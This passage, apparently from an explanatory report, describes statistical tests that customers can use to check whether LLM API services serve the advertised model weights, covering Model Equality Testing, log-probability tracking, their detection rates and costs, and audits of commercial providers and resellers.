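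### Tests for outside customers

Customers who receive only text can compare samples from a service with samples from a trusted copy. For each prompt, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies have the same token. If the service's replies match the trusted copy's replies less often than replies from the same source match each other, the service and the copy probably differ. With 25 prompts and an average of 10 samples per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

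Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that nine companies offered for four Llama models in summer 2024. They flagged 11, and each audit cost less than $1. The company Perplexity, which is unrelated to the measure, failed every test. Its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the released weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, yet the published samples are fluent. They suggest its output was less varied than the original model's.

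*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the same test to unofficial resellers of commercial models. It reports that one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official ones on two sets of questions. It also warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the samples collected.

Log-probabilities allow a more sensitive test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compared three methods on 290 altered versions of five small models, with changes as small as one more training step. The costs are calculated for a year of hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

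| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

When the researchers removed weights at random or by size, log-probability tracking reached an AUROC of 0.9 with about one weight in 1,000 removed, while Model Equality Testing needed half of them removed.

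The researchers also monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months, sending the prompt "x" every hour. Log-probabilities fluctuated even when nothing seemed to have changed, so they compared successive 24-hour windows and flagged a change only if the difference between them was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies they contacted, Lambda and Nebius, replied but would not give details. Nebius did say it made changes regularly, so a detected change may be an ordinary update.

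Only 23% of the services that responded through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. The method would also miss an error in the random draw of each token if the service reports probabilities from before that step. Intermittent faults are hard to detect too. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, an hourly request will encounter it about once every five days, and averaging over 24 requests will dilute its effect.
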